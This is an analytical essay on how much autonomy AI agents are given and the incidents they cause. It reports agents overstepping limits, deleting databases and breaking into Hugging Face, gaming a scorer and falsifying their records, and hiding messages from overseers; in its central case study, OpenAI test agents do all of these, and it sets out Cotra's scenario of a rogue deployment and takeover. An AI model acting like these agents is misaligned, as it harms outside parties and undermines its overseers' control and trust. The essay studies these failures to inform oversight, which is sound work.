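Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) probably has the most detailed evidence on how much freedom people give agents. It covers millions of interactions from two sources. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The other is the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude. The interface data covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same job, so the researchers analysed a sample of 998,481 separate tool calls. For privacy reasons, they had Claude classify the data and could check its classifications only against internal data.

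Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from the moment the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the study. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic suggests that it then fell somewhat because a rush of new users changed the mix of sessions and people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

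So most people were still using the agent in short bursts, and the near-doubling applies to a very small minority of turns. Elapsed time is also a rough measure of autonomy. A model that does the same job twice as fast will look less autonomous, and so will an agent that splits its work among several copies of itself.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

At the time, Claude Code's default was to ask users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

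Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer checking every step but watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but watching for mistakes explains only some of the interruptions. About a third were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

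The agent also stopped itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But in the sample of tool calls from other companies' products, a person was involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and only 67% for the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

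A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt set off around ten actions, and sometimes over 100. Experts in the subject got about 12 actions from each prompt, compared with five for novices. This is mildly reassuring, because the users who hand over the most work at a time tend to be those best placed to notice mistakes.

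The follow-up leaves out non-interactive sessions, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity. The figures on turn length also come only from interactive sessions, so neither study covers the sessions where agents probably have the most autonomy.

Anthropic then announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, from 14 August, software would by default review each action instead of the user in new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October, the company announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. It argued that manual approval had become a habit, since users approved 97% of requests for permission to act. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks switched off.

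The new mode gave agents much more autonomy if users had been approving each action, though it would add a check for people who moved to it after switching the checks off. But the change shows a weakness in the expectation that people will hand over control slowly, because a single supplier can change the default for many companies in a week, even though each may be cautious about giving an agent more freedom.

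### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from its first study that there was a "deployment overhang", a gap between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy users gave it. One reason was that the longest turns lengthened gradually. If users had been giving Claude as much freedom as it could handle, those turns should have become suddenly longer whenever a better model came out. The other reason was that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

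The study also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and the gap between them may overstate the overhang. The time horizon is in human working time, and an agent may finish the same task much faster. It also assumes a 50% success rate, and few companies would leave an agent alone with live customer data if it had an even chance of failing, so some of the overhang is sensible caution.

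Giving agents paid work is a better test of what they can finish. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their results were at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

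That is more than a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, although the best model still falls short on most projects. If users' habits change more slowly than this, the overhang will grow even as people give agents more freedom every month. The index measures only the quality of the finished work, so an agent that delivered an excellent design would not lose points for uploading the client's confidential files to a public website along the way.

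If the overhang is large, pausing the development of new models wouldn't stop agents from becoming more autonomous, because users could keep relaxing the controls on existing models. Tests of a new model's abilities also wouldn't show how people will end up using it. But Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts that users will hold back, so the overhang is also evidence for their view, at least while it lasts.

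### Using AI is different from running agents

Business use of AI is spreading steadily but unevenly. A quarter of US businesses use it, but more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau survey results reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

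These figures don't separate chatbots from agents, so they can't show how many businesses run agents, or what those agents can do.

Data on agents suggest that their use is much more concentrated. In Anthropic's sample, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Counting calls somewhat overstates software's share, since coding involves many small steps. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects showing activity by coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic reports. Coding agents are also being used more to operate software, which includes deploying and configuring it. This work rose from 14% to 21% of Claude Code sessions in about six months.

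*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents in interactive use at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic sells these agents and employs people who are unusually good at using them, so other companies may take years to reach this level of use, or may never reach it.

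Little of the work agents do seems dangerous. Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude scored a sample of actions for risk from 1 to 10, and few groups of actions combined high risk with high autonomy.

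But small percentages add up when agents take so many actions. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each. If 0.8% of those actions were irreversible, there would be roughly one irreversible action every three sessions. This estimate is rough because the 0.8% comes from other companies' products. Claude's risk scores are also debatable. On average, it rated unsupervised cryptocurrency trading 2.2 out of 10 and deploying bug fixes to live web applications 3.6.

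Agent use is concentrated in software, which is good evidence that most institutions are still cautious. But hospitals, shops and banks all depend on software, so a coding agent can affect their patients and customers even if those institutions would never let an agent make a medical or financial decision.

### What the incident counts include

The smallest counts are of individually documented incidents. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed roughly two dozen. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had 30 by early October. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44.

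Broader searches find more cases. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695. The largest figure comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, on OpenAI | About two dozen | Incidents that one company has disclosed |
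| Vienna database | 30 | Cases since 2022, including unauthorised deletions, intrusions, payments and interference with shutdown controls |
| METR | 44 | A selection of cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in tests and in real use |
| Cyera | 188 | Cases in which agents caused damage and no attacker was involved |
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | 695 | Incidents involving agents in two public databases, up to June 2026 |
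| Mills | Tens of thousands | Steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, in tests and in real use, including failed attempts |

METR collected the 44 cases for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. It took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR had found more than 100 solutions in its tests that it considered cheating, and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Twenty-one of the 24 public cases came from Anthropic's reports on its own models. A company that publishes more about its failures will therefore look worse in this list than one that publishes less.

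In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. METR selected interesting cases, so this share doesn't show how common deception is among all agent failures. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Some incidents came close to the severity required for a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run inside an organisation's computers without its knowledge or permission. METR thinks these agents were far from able to keep such a deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down. It also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

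*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* instead uses records from two public databases. It started with 3,754 records and narrowed them to 979 that seemed relevant, partly by searching for 98 agent products. It then removed 29 duplicates and 255 records that failed its criteria, leaving 695 cases. Such databases contain few laboratory tests. MIT's analysis of one of the two, the AI Incident Database, classes only 2% of its incidents as happening before a system's release. The 695 cases and the tens of thousands therefore come from largely different settings, so it makes little sense to treat one as a fraction of the other.

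The Axios figure is less alarming than it first appears. Some of the episodes happened while companies were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Many attempts failed, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the company. But the figure does include some real intrusions, and Mills's sources expected the total to grow.

Even careful people can count the same events differently. When OpenAI's agents posted users' images online, Mills described an episode in which 53 images leaked, while Mawson described 53 cases. A database could record this as one incident or as 53. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents would probably count as one incident, and so would the deletion of a single folder.

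Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* records separately whether an agent harmed anyone, so it includes a researcher's demonstration that an agent could leak data but doesn't count it as harm. Its totals still need careful interpretation because its definition of an agent is broad enough to include self-driving systems.

### Failures in ordinary work

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database that customers of PocketOS, a rental management platform, relied on, along with all the backups. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6 through a programming tool called Cursor, had misinterpreted a routine task. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

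The agent's access mattered more than its mistake. An agent that could reach the database but not the backups would have caused a few hours of disruption, and one that could reach neither would have caused no outage. Nine seconds is also too short for a user to notice and interrupt, so the experienced users' habit of watching and stepping in wouldn't have helped much, though it works better when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction.

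The AI Incident Database lists a similar case at DataTalks.Club, a community for people who work with data. A Claude Code agent with access to the community's live systems reportedly deleted production data. As at PocketOS, the agent needed only the access permissions to do this.

Agents can leak data just as easily. Mawson reports that coding agents uploaded internal screenshots to GitHub. An agent needs only two ordinary permissions to do this, to read the files and to upload to the site, and a company might grant both without considering what they allow together. A leak is harder to notice than a deleted database, and harder to undo because nobody can be sure who has copied the files.

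The damage in these three cases was local, and they fit the argument from ceded control well. Another of Mawson's examples is more worrying. An OpenAI agent trying to obtain another team's work published a secret access key on GitHub, splitting the key into pieces to get past security controls. A company can't prevent agents from working around safeguards like this just by telling them to be careful.

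Anthropic has also described failures inside the company that its automatic checks caught in time. One agent tried to stop programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of chips that were training AI models. Another agent, setting up read-only access to billing records, chose a role with full administrative control. A third tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an internal upload failed. Anthropic says the agents then found a safer method or asked the user.

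Near misses like these are useful evidence of how large an accident could have been. But they rarely become public, and Anthropic had a reason to publish these, since they make its new default look good.

### Why nobody can calculate a harm rate

The simplest measure of how often agents cause harm would be

harm rate = harmful incidents ÷ tasks attempted.

The rate of incidents per task is unknown, because the number of incidents is uncertain and nobody publishes the number of tasks across all the companies whose agents people use. If agents attempted a million tasks while causing Cyera's 188 cases, the rate would be about one in 5,300. If they attempted a billion, it would be one in 5.3 million. If only one case in a hundred became public, these rates would rise to one in 53 and one in 53,000. A company might reasonably give an agent access to its database at a rate of one in 5.3 million,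 but would be reckless to do so at one in 53.

Better reporting would help with only part of this problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a paper that compares incident databases, points to NASA's long-running system for reporting aviation safety problems. NASA says that because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how often problems occur in total or establish a stable trend. They are still valuable for learning how things go wrong. Aviation also has records of the number of flights, which make it possible to calculate the risk per flight, but there are no equivalent records for agents.

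Laboratory tests can measure how often agents go wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs, according to Mills, who cites Anthropic's documentation. But Anthropic designed those tests so that the model couldn't finish the task without escaping. In most real sessions an agent would have no need to escape, so the 1.5% rate can't be used to estimate the number of escape attempts in real use. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even low rates can produce tens of thousands of incidents during testing.

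Anthropic has come closest to publishing a rate for how often agents cause harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and used an AI model to grade the harm in each one. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was 2.4% among flagged sessions in which software reviewed the actions.

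These rates cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of all sessions it flagged. The 2.4% would correspond to 24 seriously harmful sessions per million if it flagged one session in a thousand, or 240 if it flagged one in a hundred. Both figures could be too low, since the safety systems may miss some harm. The comparison also doesn't prove that automatic review made sessions safer, because the people who chose it may have differed from those who didn't and used it for different kinds of work.

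A rate wouldn't show the total harm either. If agents became twice as reliable while people gave them ten times as much work, the rate would halve but the total harm would rise fivefold. A company choosing an agent would care about the rate, and a government about the total harm. Both would also need to know how severe the incidents were, because a million misfiled documents matter less than one shared weakness that takes down a thousand companies.

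Without such data, people often turn to surveys by firms that sell security or monitoring products. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff for Splunk, a monitoring company that Cisco owns. In it, 38% said that their organisation had no clearly defined responsibility for monitoring AI. They may well be right, and that would be a real problem, but the survey measures what staff believe about their employers' arrangements, not how often agents cause damage. Splunk also benefits if readers conclude that they need more monitoring.

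Forecasts from consultancies need similar caution. According to Mawson, the research firm Gartner predicts that by 2029 at least 70% of organisations using agents in production will have had a significant "service, security or cost incident", partly because of poor controls. That category could include both a stolen customer database and an unexpectedly large bill.

METR wants AI companies to log agent incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records of what the agents did and interview staff. They would try to find out whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further in other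 circumstances. To calculate harm rates from the logs, companies would also have to publish how many sessions their agents ran, and with what permissions. Anthropic's studies suggest that a company can collect much of this data for its own products without staff reading users' conversations. Collecting it would be harder for agents that other firms build on the company's models, because the company sees only separate requests and often can't tell whether an action was part of a test or real business.

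## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

METR tried this kind of investigation that same summer, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to break in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own inquiry, which OpenAI also published as a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI let the three of them read the agents' messages and reasoning.

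The attack is a hard test for all three views. The agents were excellent hackers and had far more freedom than OpenAI intended, and OpenAI knew more about AI safeguards than almost anyone.

### A hacking test with safeguards reduced

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to find the upper limit of its models' hacking abilities. In each task, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions were to use only the specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because the test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it.

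OpenAI meant each agent to work in its own sandbox, without internet access or contact with other agents. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and let some of them run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

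### Two months of warnings

The behaviour began during training, well before this round of tests. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on the shared service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and left their own, turning the service into an improvised message board.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from environments meant to block it | Around this time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
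| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the shared service | A security alert led OpenAI staff to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security investigation, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, regained internet access and found Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed online | OpenAI didn't notice |
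| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate |
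| 20–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the tests down | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

The team that saw the problem in late May noticed both main parts of it, unauthorised communication and unauthorised internet access. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the message board or understand what communication between agents meant. They treated the outage as a security fault and fixed it. Rebuilding the service erased the board as a side effect.

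Agents regained internet access by a different route within about a day of the restart. This counts against the argument that each failed attempt makes the next one harder. OpenAI had learnt from the outage and repaired the flaws it knew about, but it hadn't recognised that its agents were working together to get around restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis fits these events better, since mild forms of the behaviour did appear first. But early signs only help if the people who see them understand what they mean and can stop the work.

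At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The attack went beyond local damage because it reached an organisation that had no part in the test, but it fell well short of large-scale damage.

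AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face used it to pick out the intrusion from routine security alerts, and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked this analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model on its own computers.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

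In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test and had broken into Hugging Face to get them. Wijk and colleagues found a different explanation. Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness.

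OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Submitting ended an agent's run, so it was hard for any agent to discover this and tell the others. Hundreds of agents instead spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked, but none of this raised their scores.

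About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another confirmed it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

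The evidence about motives comes from the reasoning that the models wrote as they worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and allowed several motives for each agent:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it
- 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login details more generally
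- 21 wanted to help other agents

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The agents' restraint was sometimes inconsistent. When one proposed emailing a researcher to request access to a dataset, another vetoed the email as social engineering, although the agents were already breaking into computers.

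None of these agents alerted a person. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. These cases were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The researchers found little sign of attempts to deceive people, although better falsification would have been harder to find.

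### How much the outside investigation can establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Almost all their evidence comes from 7 to 13 July. They didn't investigate the earlier message boards in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or how well the company's safeguards worked. They also couldn't run the research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

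Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than three people could read in the time they had, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents missed data, reported differences that didn't exist, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, their analysis didn't make clear that an agent had used a misleading description to disguise a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them.

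The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the claims about motives. The researchers could usually trace a message to the agent that wrote it, and they estimate that their transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Deciding why an agent acted required much more interpretation, and the researchers didn't check the motive labels in detail.

OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report before publication. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about the text. They stand by the findings, but an investigator who needs a company's invitation is in a weaker position than one who can demand access.

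### The causes OpenAI identifies

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns, some of which its own training had strengthened.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. During training, OpenAI told one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the research model.

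Persistence made this worse, because agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they worked. They presumably work longest on tasks they can't solve, so these figures don't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of a long run.

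The agents' unauthorised communication probably grew out of a useful skill. OpenAI trains models to use a tool to divide work among several agents. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised other ways to communicate, and the more serious cases became more common as training went on. Rare behaviour matters when a company runs so many agents, because once one agent starts a message board, the others only have to find it.

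The agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent was about to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but paused, writing that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to give it.

These explanations are plausible, but the claims about training rely on OpenAI's own account, since Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate them. A rise in cheating during training also doesn't prove that this cheating caused the attack. OpenAI could test this by training similar models without rewarding cheating, then giving them the same impossible tasks in a properly isolated environment.

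OpenAI also blames the lack of safeguards. It used software to monitor agents' reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions it uses in its commercial products cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task by a factor of more than 100. These findings support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that known controls would have worked. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the attack, so the estimate may overstate what OpenAI could have caught in July.

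### Did the models do as OpenAI asked?

In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the models did not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The security analyst Rich Mogull (2026) writes in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* that the AI went rogue to achieve its defined objective, not because it had turned on people. In Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of intelligence at Cambridge, says the models kept to their fundamental goal and showed no sign of scheming.

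The attack began with an assigned task, and most of the agents were still trying to pass the test. Neither investigation found evidence that they hated people or wanted power for its own sake. The attack is not a clear example of a dangerous AI inventing an entirely new purpose.

But an instruction includes limits as well as a goal, and an agent that breaks the limits to reach the goal has not followed the instruction. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. The August findings support him. OpenAI's instructions restricted agents to the specified weakness, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their permission.

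The agents' goals also shifted more than these early comments suggested. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One agent with plenty of working time left called its sacrifice "rational" after other agents pressed it to go ahead. Many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so they may have had little to lose. Still, OpenAI had asked each agent to solve one problem alone, not to help hundreds of other agents cheat.

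### Was it just carelessness?

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport blames the attack on OpenAI's sloppiness rather than on an agent going rogue. ExploitGym tests whether AI can break into systems, so Newport finds it unsurprising that a model with its safeguards removed did so. Newport cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI its approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", and that staff were unsurprised when one happened.

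The evidence of carelessness has become stronger since Newport wrote, and now includes the sighting in late May, the decision in June not to stop the test, and the lack of monitoring. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing itself was normal, but that OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world. Without a physical connection to other systems, the agents could not have reached them, however well they could hack.

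Later findings fit Newport's description of the agents less well. It assumes that one program, guided by one model, went looking for the answers to a challenge. Newport wrote in July and couldn't have known about the 1,200 agents or their efforts to falsify records. But these findings undermine the conclusion that nothing fundamentally surprising had happened. The models' hacking ability may have been predictable, but few people expected separate agents to find each other, agree on rules and spend days on a shared project.

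OpenAI's carelessness also doesn't make the agents less dangerous. Its mistakes fit the argument from ceded control, but the agents' hacking skill mattered too. OpenAI hadn't knowingly given them internet access or permission to enter Hugging Face, so they obtained much of their freedom themselves. A weaker model in the same badly protected environment would probably have caused far less trouble.

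### Was it more than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, reached a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, writing that the July attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with typical reward hacking six months earlier. A typical documented case then involved a single agent that altered a test or looked up an answer. The agents in the July attack worked together on a far larger scale, pursued a more ambitious goal and tried harder to cover their tracks.

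Cotra thinks AI agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027, six months after the essay. They would then have to keep it hidden. In Cotra's scenario, they bring newer and more capable models into the group, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and gradually gain control of the company's AI development. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the company's models. Cotra considers this path plausible, but the six-month forecast covers only the ability to set up the rogue deployment.

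Parts of the July attack support the forecast. The second message board operated for 11 days before an alert prompted OpenAI to investigate, and by then agents were gaining administrator control of a research cluster. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. The attack's busiest phase also ended without anyone deciding to end it. In the early hours of 12 July, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect an external process shut the agents down.

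"More than halfway" is harder to defend, because nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. The remaining steps could be much harder than those the agents have already taken. In July, they overloaded a shared service and left tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI could read them. They also lost their access soon after people began looking. A lasting rogue deployment would have to survive a determined search, and OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring.

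Cotra answers that these agents weren't trying hard to hide from people, and could easily have hidden if they had been as concerned about human investigators as about the scorer. That may be true, but the outside investigation didn't examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Researchers could give similar agents a reason to hide from people, in an environment with no outside connections, and see how long they go undetected.

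The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote, in a passage quoted by the newsletter The Peak, that public evidence was consistent with agents having set up persistent rogue deployments after 12 July. This is true, but mostly because there is so little independent evidence about that period. OpenAI says it rebuilt the compromised cluster. It reported that it had shut down all work with the research model and related models by 23 July, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. There is no evidence that agents had hidden that version, but OpenAI evidently had trouble keeping track of its own models.

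80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the attack the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI so badly that the AI's actions would have been a serious felony if a human had committed them. OpenAI lost control for a time, but it could still identify the models and shut them down once it knew what was happening. The attack is therefore weak evidence that AI can escape control permanently, but much better evidence that a company can lose control without noticing.

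### Did pooled skill amount to broad autonomy?

The agents had a great deal of autonomy. They chose new goals, divided up the work and attacked another company without a person approving any of it. Pooling their work helped them continue. The agent that started the July message board handed its notes to another agent that had the same task and much more working time left. That agent became a coordinator, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with the coordinator.

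Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. For example, agents whose runs were about to end could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the others afterwards. But the researchers say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Much of the agents' coordination went badly. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when none did. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

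The group was also much less varied than its size suggests, because nearly all its members were copies of one model. Imas and colleagues' formula implies that adding copies doesn't fix a weakness they all share. For example, hundreds of agents organised their work around the mistaken belief about the scorer for days without correcting it.

The agents combined broad autonomy with a fairly narrow set of skills. They could hack, write software and organise other agents, which is more than the argument from skill requires. A lasting loss of control would probably require agents to earn money, win people's cooperation and stay hidden from investigators, and these agents didn't show that they could do any of those things. They also depended on OpenAI's computers, and most of them disappeared when their runs stopped.

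Later agents reused what the earlier ones had learnt. After 13 July, a new set of agents found the message board and began using the same method of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator control of the shared service by using material that earlier agents had left behind. To end the incident, OpenAI had to stop the agents and also find and remove what they had left for their successors.

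## Who supervises agents while they run

OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In ordinary use, up to four parties supervise an agent: the user, the business whose systems it works in, the company that developed the model, and sometimes an outside assessor. They see different things and have very different amounts of time to react.

| Supervisor | What they see | What they can stop | How fast they have to act |
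|---|---|---|---|
| User | The action the agent wants to take next, and whatever progress it displays | One action, or the whole session | Before the action if the agent waits, otherwise within seconds |
| Business | Activity in its own accounts, files and networks | Access to anything it controls | In advance, by setting permissions |
| Developer | Actions, and often the reasoning the model writes as it works | A session, a test or a training run | Minutes to hours |
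| Outside assessor | What the developer agrees to show | Nothing directly | Weeks to months |

### The user who approves actions

A user who approves every action has direct control over the agent. The agent waits for each approval, so the user has no fixed deadline, but users want the work finished and get more requests as they run more agents.

Suppose an agent makes one request a minute and a careful answer takes 30 seconds. One agent would take up half the user's time. Five agents would need

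5 × 60 × 30 seconds = 9,000 seconds,

or two and a half hours of review for every hour of work. Even a user who did nothing else could give each request only 12 seconds. Software could approve the routine requests and pass on, say, one in 20. That would leave 15 an hour, or about seven and a half minutes of careful reading, but the user would then depend on the software to pick the right 15.

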